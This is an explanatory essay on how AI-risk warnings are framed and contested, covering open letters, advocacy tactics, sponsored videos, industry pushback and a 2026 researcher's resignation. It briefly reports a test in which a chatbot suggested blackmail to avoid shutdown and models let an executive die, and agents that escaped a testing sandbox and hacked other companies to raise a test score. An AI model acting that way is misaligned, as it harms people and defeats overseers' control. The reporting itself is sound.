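| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI that rivals human intelligence can pose profound risks | "Can"; no probability | Six-month pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 people, including Musk and Wozniak |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | A too-powerful AI built under present conditions kills everyone | "I expect" | Indefinite worldwide halt, by force if necessary | Yudkowsky alone |
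| Extinction statement, May 2023 | AI poses a risk of extinction | None | None, beyond treating the risk as a priority | Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods kills everyone | Near certainty | International halt to work on superintelligence | Endorsers including Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the actor Stephen Fry |
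| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Only implied: nobody yet knows how to build it safely | None | Prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it | More than 134,000 people, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry |

Altman had complained that the pause letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed that the new letter's 22-word sentence was hardly more nuanced, but that it dropped the pause. Without that demand, the head of an AI company had little reason to refuse, since he could sign and still approve a larger training run without contradicting himself. The sentence includes no date, probability, explanation of how extinction would happen, or call for anyone in particular to act.

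The Center for AI Safety had a decent reason for keeping its *Statement on AI Risk* vague. It said it wanted to open up discussion and show people who worried about the most severe risks how many experts shared their worry. In its forum announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, it also wrote of moving existential risk further into the "overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without losing respectability. Vagueness helps because a scientist who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 50% can both sign. The signatures are good evidence that these people thought extinction worth naming in public, but little evidence of what any of them would give up to prevent it.

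The center also checked signatures more carefully than the institute had, confirming each one by email or personal contact. Pranksters had added false names to the pause letter after somebody shared it too early, as the institute admitted in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some of the real signatories later hedged. Institute staff had written the text after consulting Bengio and others, and most signatories first saw it when asked to sign.

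A short statement can still fail to win over executives. The 2025 Superintelligence Statement is only eight words longer than the extinction statement, but it contains a demand, and the company heads seem not to have signed it. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* urged Musk, Hassabis and Dario Amodei to sign, since each had said he would slow down if he could, or at least wished for more time.

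The statement gained support across the political spectrum, including from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. People with such different politics could sign it partly because the text leaves so much open, including who would enforce the ban and who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus. In the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, who helped found the institute, said experts "want to ban it".

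Tegmark also said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The institute's poll had found that 5% supported the current unregulated development, so he was counting everyone else as opposed to the race. A better figure for his purpose, from the same poll, is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that the statement didn't cover how to carry out a moratorium or how hard that would be. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. That has happened with other causes, but readers can't properly judge a ban until someone has worked them out.

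By the summer of 2026 a pause had become much easier to mention. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that in June Anthropic became the first leading lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). The earlier statements may have helped make these calls possible. But Anthropic had also disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, which gave it new reasons for concern unrelated to how anyone had worded earlier warnings.

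### Ways of softening a warning

The easiest way to soften a warning is to leave out the probability. None of the three jointly signed texts gives one. A group of signatories would struggle to agree on a number, and critics would quote it for years. But the omission deprives readers of important information, because a government might reasonably accept some delay to avoid a 1% chance of extinction and go to almost any length to avoid a 50% chance.

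Another method is to begin with harms that people already recognize. The pause letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs before nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. Its first reference was to a paper that Gebru had co-written, but she criticized the letter within days. Hardin's announcement likewise starts its list of concerns with economic displacement, goes on to civil liberties and national security, and ends with "even the possibility of human extinction". The institute says it cares about present harms, and there's no reason to doubt it. Still, someone who skims the list could easily conclude that the proposed ban is mainly about jobs.

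The word "security" helps with officials because members of any party can use it. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and Hardin's list of notable signatories opens with Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the word usually suggests an enemy, such as a terrorist using AI to design a weapon. Many of these organizations most fear a system that slips out of its owners' control without any enemy involved, which is harder to describe as a security problem.

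Safety advocates also quote the companies they criticize. The pause letter cited OpenAI's remark that developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increase computing power, and added, "That point is now." Russell defended the 2025 statement by saying that AI's own developers see a significant chance that it will cause human extinction. It's hard to dismiss a claim as fringe when the industry has already made it, although critics can answer that companies gain from making their products sound powerful.

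Experiments are probably the most useful substitute for a bare forecast, because a skeptic can examine them. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic's security team in 2022, later founded Palisade Research to give policymakers something concrete to look at. It studies how AI systems can evade human control. But researchers usually have to set up an artificial situation to see this behavior. An official who accepts the result still has to decide what it implies about a much more capable system in the real world.

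The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes this kind of restraint further than any campaign group does. It summarizes published research and makes no specific policy recommendations, which helps governments that disagree about regulation accept the same document. The report describes the drawback as an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may adopt measures that don't work, while those who wait for firm evidence may act only after the harm has occurred. Relying on published evidence works well for risks that build up gradually but badly for an event that would happen once.

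### What experts complained about in 2023 and 2024

*Big Picture AI Safety*, the source of the 17 expert interviews that Transformer cited on insularity, records how experts judged the way their field presented itself when these arguments were newer. The interviewer spoke to them between March 2023 and February 2024, and chose them for their seniority, for variety of opinion and background, and because they were easy to track down. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The interviewer approached some MIRI staff, but nobody was available, so the interviews include no one from MIRI. This is a real gap because many of the respondents criticized MIRI.

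Respondents complained most often that the field relied too much on theoretical argument, was too insular, and put people off by pushing weird or extreme views. Other common complaints were that calling for a pause had been unhelpful, that the field had neglected policy, and that it had sped up the race between the leading AI companies by supporting them. The respondents reached no consensus and often raised different complaints.

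Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, said that outsiders can't easily tell good intentions from a quest for power when both lead to the same actions. Daniel Filan, a researcher, compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change having founded the three biggest oil companies. Transformer quotes both remarks, which suggest that a calm tone doesn't earn trust if listeners are suspicious of what the speakers are doing.

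These complaints date from just after GPT-4. Researchers now have many more experiments to cite, so the complaint about theory is probably somewhat weaker. MIRI's leaders long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders at their Berkeley offices, and Soares toured to promote the book.

The list also implies two aims that are hard to combine. The field has to talk to more people to become less insular, but it has to be careful about what it tells them if it wants to sound less extreme.

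### Restraint, plain speech or a broad coalition

Leicht makes the fullest case for restraint in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He thinks trying to build a mass movement would endanger both experts' credibility and the genuine public support that regulation already has.

He argues that few people will march over technical arguments about losing control of AI, so organizers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality or the environment, and make very simple claims. He cited the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as an early sign of this simplification. But useful policy keeps changing with the technology. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, he argues, its demand would now be unworkable, and its members might treat any new demand as a betrayal. Road safety campaigners can move on from seat belts to speed limits because they can count deaths, but a fall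 in the risk of extinction can't be observed.

He also expects opponents to blame careful organizations for whatever the crowd does. Most people know little about AI safety, so a badly behaved protest might be the first thing they learn about it, and shared funders would make it easy to link the protest to those organizations. He accepts that radicals can help moderates in some movements, but only when the public sees the two as clearly separate.

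Leicht's evidence for the value of public support is a 2025 vote in which 99 senators struck down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He thinks they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous, and that supporters of the ban could have dismissed the same opposition if safety funders had been organizing it. This is plausible, but it is only one vote, and we can't know how it would have gone with a funded movement. He would prefer narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, which has combined youth advocacy with legislation against sexual images of children. Experts could still tell officials what they believe under this approach.

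Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks experts hide how worried they are about AI, and that they shouldn't. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so someone who treats extinction as an obvious and serious problem is more likely to get a serious answer than someone who seems embarrassed to bring it up. Much of his evidence came from his own conversations. People who agree to talk to him may be unusually open to his message, so his experience is weak evidence of how a junior policy adviser would be received in a hostile office.

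Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, made a harsher argument in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023). They wrote that many people in AI safety privately wanted the race toward AGI to stop but publicly backed milder measures, and described this as strategy. They considered this dishonest and self-defeating, because if everyone who wants a halt talks as though it were out of the question, each of them will conclude that no serious person supports one.

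That second point is strong, and it doesn't depend on accusing anyone of lying, an accusation that sometimes goes too far. An advocate who prefers a ban but campaigns for a transparency law because it might pass deceives nobody unless she claims, to a senator for example, that the law would solve the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, has made a related complaint about colleagues who are too friendly with AI companies and so avoid proposing anything that would hurt the companies much.

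The organizers quoted in Transformer prefer to start with what the public already dislikes. Alex McCoy of Humans First expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these "symptoms" of an underlying problem, a small group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. People who worry about the symptoms first may still fear the rest, he said: "It doesn’t mean that they don’t believe in Skynet." Sherman calls these subjects "side roads" to existential risk. Akshyae Singh, the accelerator founder, complains that people in the field want absolute proof that something will work before they try it, which nobody can supply for a kind of coalition that doesn't exist yet.

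A coalition needs some common aim. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that climate groups can use very different tactics because they all want to limit warming. She wasn't sure people worried about AI could agree on anything comparable. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, feared that passionate allies with a poor grasp of the subject would overwhelm the experts, citing arguments over data centers' water use. PauseAI US tries to avoid this by welcoming people with any worry about AI as long as they accept its proposed solutions. It also tries to keep its message bipartisan because climate change became a partisan issue in the United States.

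An organization could speak bluntly to senators, as Soares recommends, and talk about jobs at a rally, as McCoy does. It would then have to keep the two messages consistent, since reporters and opponents will see both. It would also have to decide which aim came first if lawmakers offered a jobs law that left out extinction.

### Paying for an audience

By 2026 several organizations were paying to reach people who don't read policy papers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views combined, while one paid collaboration with an established creator drew 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Singh's eight-week fellowship asks experienced creators to devote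 60% of their output during the program to AI's effects on society, a subject that includes workplace automation as well as catastrophe.

Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel *Species*, told the fellows about a video of his that had initially flopped. It covered an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper, and the video then reached 10 million views.

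Anthropic's researchers had tested whether models would cancel an emergency alert and leave an executive to die, in a scenario they described as extremely contrived, so the new title had some basis. But the researchers would probably have worded it differently, and it gave millions of people a first impression. A viewer who later learned how artificial the test was might feel cheated. The view count doesn't show how much the word itself mattered, because YouTube may have started recommending the video for other reasons. Still, 10 million views will encourage other creators to try the same thing.

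Other creators are milder. Hank Green, who hosts the *SciShow* series that ControlAI sponsored, said he leans toward thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the opposing views seriously. Some of the sponsored videos discuss how fast AI is improving or odd behavior in existing systems, but leave out the worst forecasts. But Ladish has found that when he tells strangers in bars and airports, "I think we might all die," they become curious.

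Sponsoring a video gives an organization a large audience and some distance from the exact wording, but the organization also gives up control. This is odd in a field where some groups inspect the signs at their own protests. A press officer can spend a week on a 22-word statement, while the title that millions of people will remember is picked by a creator whose income depends on views.

### Have AI safety groups cried wolf?

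Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, said in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had the same problem as the boy who cried wolf. Companies kept releasing new systems, the world hadn't ended, and people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions.

The best-known texts contain few predictions that could have failed by now. The pause letter doesn't predict that a model more powerful than GPT-4 would cause a catastrophe. The institute wrote in its FAQs that it might be wrong about how soon such systems would match human abilities. The extinction statement has no date. Yudkowsky's forecast in TIME depends on somebody building a too-powerful AI, and he would say nobody has yet. Hardin's announcement says leading experts believe superintelligence is less than ten years away, but that forecast can't fail until about 2035.

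The institute complained in the pause letter that nobody, including their creators, could reliably control the most powerful systems, and at least that part has held up well. Axios reported that in July 2026 OpenAI revealed its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. This is good evidence of poor control but much weaker evidence for extinction, which would require many further steps.

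The more confident a warning was, the more a quiet period should count against it. Suppose one group gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within a decade and a skeptic gives 0.1%. The group then gives a quiet decade a probability of 0.9, and the skeptic gives it 0.999. If the decade passes quietly, an observer should multiply the odds in the group's favor by 0.9/0.999, or about 0.90, a small drop. Had the group said 95%, the factor would be 0.05/0.999, and its odds would fall to about a twentieth of what they were. A group that never gives a number can't be tested this way, but its critics can then attribute any prediction they like to it.

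The charge applies more strongly to demands than to forecasts. The Future of Life Institute drew its line at GPT-4, which gave ordinary readers the impression that anything beyond GPT-4 was dangerous. Companies have since released many stronger models. People infer a forecast from a threshold, even though an advocate can correctly say that the line was a precaution, just as someone can buy fire insurance without predicting a fire. Leicht is right that some early thresholds look far too low now.

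Some older false alarms were about lesser harms. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model, for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse. Many people wrongly remember OpenAI warning that GPT-2 might destroy the world.

The charge is mostly unfair to the organizations' formal statements so far. It may become fairer as video creators do more of the public communication. ControlAI's collaborations have included a video called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", a title that could lead viewers to think the danger was only days away.

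### A proposed code for claims

Organizations could settle arguments about tone by agreeing in advance on how much evidence a claim needs. Navaie, whose pilot found no outside checks in ten alignment papers, has proposed a code with eight principles. Under it, researchers would register their plans, release their materials, report failures and conflicts of interest, and match the strength of each claim to its support. They would have someone independent try to refute any major safety claim, preserve their data and models for later checking, and publish hostile reviews beside the original work. They would also keep a running list of what they don't know and label conjecture.

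Claims face stricter requirements when more depends on them. Someone exploring an early idea need only mark it as conjecture, note the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that some method reduces catastrophic risk would need outside replication or adversarial testing. The full set of rules would apply to claims used to justify releasing a system or making a governance decision.

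Navaie wrote the code for research papers, mainly to prevent false reassurance. He thinks other researchers should treat every claim of safety as false until it survives serious attempts to refute it. But the top tier covers claims used to justify governance decisions, including those behind a call for a worldwide halt. None of the five public texts would come close to passing. That is a weak criticism of a one-sentence statement, which nobody could footnote properly, but it would be a fair criticism of a research report cited in support.

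The code is more directly useful for deciding what to leave out. Researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold details, such as when a paper would help someone build a weapon. Navaie would let them do so only after a committee that includes outsiders had weighed the threat and set a date or condition for reconsidering. A public log would record that they had withheld something and name the people who approved it, and anyone could appeal to a new committee. No organization keeps a comparable record when its press office removes a probability from a draft.

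Navaie had eight alignment papers scored against the code to see whether people could apply it consistently. The scorers' agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement, but Navaie has not yet tested whether papers that follow the code are more reliable.

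## How do companies, governments and critics move the line?

Even if an AI safety organization follows all its own rules, others may still treat it as fringe. Politicians, investors, companies and journalists all influence which warnings sound respectable, and few of them care how carefully the organization words its reports.

### Labels and motives

David Sacks, a venture investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, has called the network of safety groups and their donors the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase plays on "military-industrial complex" and implies that the fear persists because people earn a living from it. In October 2025 he also accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that rules meant to restrain an industry end up protecting its leading firms, often because smaller competitors can't afford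 to comply.

Critics often accuse the same people of being doomers and of pursuing regulatory capture, although the two charges are hard to combine. A doomer sincerely believes something foolish, while a company pursuing regulatory capture is shrewd and doesn't need to believe its own warnings. Tyndall similarly called science practical or impractical depending on his opponent.

By September 2026 the Trump administration had a broader target, the effective altruism movement. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the administration was attacking the movement for promoting AI "doom", and that critics saw this as a distraction from the public's growing concern. Most voters have probably never met an effective altruist, so officials can apply the label to almost anyone who wants AI regulated.

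Opponents also criticized the people who test AI systems. METR, a nonprofit, measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks and checks companies' claims about risk. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) compared such evaluators to the researchers who once advised social media companies on disinformation, whom the foundation regards as partisan censors. It objected that METR's chief executive had supported open borders, and that METR works with the RAND Corporation, which gets over half its money from the federal government. Neither fact affects whether METR's measurements are accurate. But the article also called METR Anthropic's favored evaluator, which is a fair concern if Congress requires companies to admit outside inspectors, because companies shouldn't choose their own inspectors.

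Some of the same language comes from the left. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, called the beliefs behind the race for superintelligence "cult-like". She complains that mainstream debate treats some conclusions as settled, such as the claim that AI is the most transformative technology ever, while leaving out the stranger beliefs that produced them. Her observation helps explain how a fringe idea becomes respectable, but it doesn't refute the conclusions, since someone can reach them from evidence about current systems without holding the stranger beliefs.

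AI executives also draw the line. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei distanced himself from "doomerism", which he thought had peaked in 2023 and 2024, when its language was "reminiscent of religion or science fiction". In the same essay, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), he said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023. So he accepted much of the earlier warning but treated the people who gave it as excitable. By September he was complaining that Anthropic's own work on risk had brought accusations of hype and doomerism.

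A government can also redraw the line by renaming an office. In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said people had used national security as a guise for censorship and regulation. Less than a year later, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, the administration's contempt for safety concerns had turned into "a mild panic" over a powerful new model. The National Security Agency was using the model to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products, and the renamed center was assigned to review new systems.

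After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, critics could blame talk of doom for violence as well as for bad policy. That charge puts pressure on every group that talks about extinction, including those that have never broken a law, because no group can prove that all its listeners are harmless.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Elon Musk was suing to stop the company from restructuring as a more conventional business, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether he was behind its critics.

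Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, a California bill on AI transparency that Encode supported. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, so it was reasonable to ask who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with him.

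That answers part of the complaint, since a group that joins a lawsuit, even as an outside adviser to the court, can expect questions about its connection to the parties. It is much less clear why OpenAI needed messages about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, who led the company's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his career by saying so.

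Tyler Johnston, who runs The Midas Project, a small watchdog nonprofit, also received a subpoena. He said that Musk did not fund the group and that insurers later refused to cover it because of the dispute. A large company can absorb the cost of a document request, but an organization with a few employees may have to give up other work to answer one. That burden could discourage criticism even if the company's lawyers were thinking only of the lawsuit.

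### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. An early target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety bill and was running for Congress. In Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Bores said his opponents seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

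Around the same time, the super PAC's nonprofit arm ran advertisements calling for some AI standards to protect children and jobs. Even a group set up to fight regulation apparently thought opposing all of it would sound extreme.

More industry money followed. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reported that Innovation Council Action, a new group approved by Sacks, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans. The article also said that Anthropic had set up its own bipartisan committee with money from employees.

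By the November 2026 elections, supporters of regulation were outspending the industry's side. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) put total spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November. Groups favoring light-touch regulation had spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups $44.4 million, about 61% of the total. A few weeks earlier, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) had found that Leading the Future reported no new donations in the previous quarter.

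The two main populist groups opposed eleven candidates, and all eleven lost. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers. These results are good evidence that attacking the AI industry had become safe for politicians, but much weaker evidence that voters accept forecasts of extinction. People can vote against a data center because of noise or electricity bills, and a political committee can improve its record by opposing candidates who were going to lose anyway.

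### The critics' best case

Critics have reason to question how AI safety work is funded. AlgorithmWatch, a European group that studies automated decisions, counted $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research. Open Philanthropy also has ties to Anthropic, a company it might be expected to criticize. Its main donor, Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and its co-founder, Karnofsky, went to work there. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. None of this was secret, but someone who hears the same warning from a company, a nonprofit and a researcher may think three independent sources agree, when all three have received money from overlapping donors.

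*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raised the question of self-interest more directly. In September 2026, Amodei had called for slower development and proposed a plan to regulate the industry. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. A general slowdown could help whichever company is ahead, but that doesn't explain why Altman and Musk, whose companies were behind, also welcomed the proposal. They may have wanted relief from the cost of racing, or they may simply have been worried.

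A more common accusation is that companies talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful. David Krueger, an AI researcher, rejected this in testimony to Canada's Parliament, recorded on openparliament.ca. He said that these worries began decades ago, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, although he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. That history is good evidence that marketing departments didn't invent the idea, but it doesn't explain why a particular executive repeats it in the weeks before a share sale.

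The most important criticism is about whether the safety community's claims can be tested, not about its motives. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the community has no standard argument for outsiders to examine, and that no observation seems able to count against its central story. They work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human labor, so they have an obvious interest in the question. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that it is unreasonable to accept only empirical evidence. That's true, since people often have to plan for events they have never seen, but someone who argues from theory should still be able to name a possible result in the next few years that would make them less worried.

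Critics also object to numerical estimates of the risk. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, called estimates of annihilation useless and said that people who discuss existential risk often mean very different things by it. A critic who thinks the chance is practically zero needs an argument just as much as someone who puts it at 10%, since neither has measured it. Amodei raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that treating AI as a throw of the dice, with a fixed chance of disaster, ignores how much the outcome depends on what developers and governments do.

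### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Later in the thread he said that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything", and that no other human activity was as dangerous.

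He also wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it may wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that they are not saying so as a marketing stunt. In the same post, reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), he claimed that people in the field police their own language. He said many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

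The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The first had 169 million views within five days. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted far less attention. According to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million.

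Senior people then publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. He said in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The writer Cal Newport, who quotes the post, was appalled and described the company as having threatened to kill billions of people.

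Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were generally more worried. He said companies continue partly for commercial reasons and partly because they expect less responsible rivals to get there first. He added that many staff "desperately want to slow down". Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution".

Within days, Amodei published his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which said that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. On 13 September he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." The same day, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him as saying that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks.

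By mid-September, Coxon's description of the danger was close to the official view of the company he had left, but his remedy still went well beyond what the company would accept. Coxon had written that the world might need a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

People who doubted Coxon mostly questioned his motives. Goedecke's *They really do think AI might kill everyone* lists some of their theories, including that he was campaigning for regulation, promoting himself, or trying to raise the share prices of AI companies. Others thought he couldn't be sincere, because someone who believed his warning would be bombing data centers. That last argument leaves a worried person no acceptable way to speak, because it treats peaceful warnings as proof of dishonesty, and bombing a data center would be terrorism.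 Gizmodo called him a "doomlord" and remarked that his news was not new.

Some of the criticisms were about facts. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* exclusive about the resignation. The article appeared 18 minutes before Coxon's thread, and three AI policy accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes. This suggests that he planned the announcement with other people, as anyone hoping to be heard would. Critics also noted that he had joined Anthropic only in July, so he had spent most of his three years at OpenAI. That is a reasonable reason to doubt how much he knew about Anthropic, but it matters much less because his colleagues agreed with him.

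The theory about share prices is weak. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave, shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) found that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible public relations mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". The suspicion at least makes sense in Hubinger's case, because he still worked at the company. But telling investors that a company has no plan for controlling its main product would be a strange way to promote its shares.

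Johnston, the nonprofit director who had received OpenAI's subpoena, wrote *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) for The Midas Project's newsletter, Model Republic. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, picked out dozens of accounts, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", and criticizing METR. Posts of all nine kinds spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

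He concluded that much of the backlash came from an overlapping group of accounts tied to the White House, the AI industry and its political committees, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. He also found that people with no known industry ties posted heavily, including a few on the left who regard safety fears as hype. He conceded that many well-funded groups promote the opposite message and deserve skepticism too.

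Johnston's analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part in the backlash, because the accounts are public and he names them. It is weaker evidence that they organized it. He searched for attacks and then looked at who had made them, so his sample can't be used to estimate what share of all criticism came from the industry. Thousands of people reacting independently to a post with over 170 million views would also produce a spike. In January, for *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), he had found suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to block sales of advanced chips to China. Such similar wording is better evidence of coordination than posts appearing at the same time.

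Employees who speak out risk dismissal as well as hostile posts. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which led to claims of a chilling effect on those who remained. A firing can frighten colleagues even if the employer had a good reason, because they rarely learn all the details. The effect is hard to measure because people who decide to keep quiet don't usually say so. One rough test is whether researchers at the leading companies respond to the next public resignation as openly as they responded to Coxon's.

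### How far the line has moved

Even before these events, experts were more sympathetic to worries about catastrophe than the word "fringe" suggests. *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the basic arguments for expecting a loss of control. It holds that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Many of the 78% must therefore have had other reasons for concern, perhaps including misuse by people, and many of the unconcerned experts had probably never considered the argument.

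By late 2026 some of the most alarming forecasts came from people in positions of authority. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon resigned. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Yudkowsky published a comparable warning in 2023 as an outsider whom many researchers considered extreme.

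Governments have moved the line less consistently. On 14 September Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On 4 October, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), he created a task force on the subject under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting the group commissioned a report on risks including loss of control over models. In November, Trump said he didn't mind guardrails, and later said his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". By setting up a body to study the danger, Trump stopped treating it as pure fantasy, whatever he calls it in public, but he may still do very little about it.

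In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), a 30 November statement from his office, British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Self-improving AI had been a specialist's worry a few years earlier. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British law, so his government would not be bound for some time.

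The American public is more cautious about AI than its government. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) found that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask* (Our World in Data, 2026) compared five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. It also cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

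A year earlier, existential risk had ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the poll that Transformer cited. The two results are compatible, because someone can be somewhat concerned about extinction and far more concerned about losing a job. Quinnipiac also polled in the month when Coxon's posts were circulating widely, and some of the concern it measured may fade.

### What caused the change

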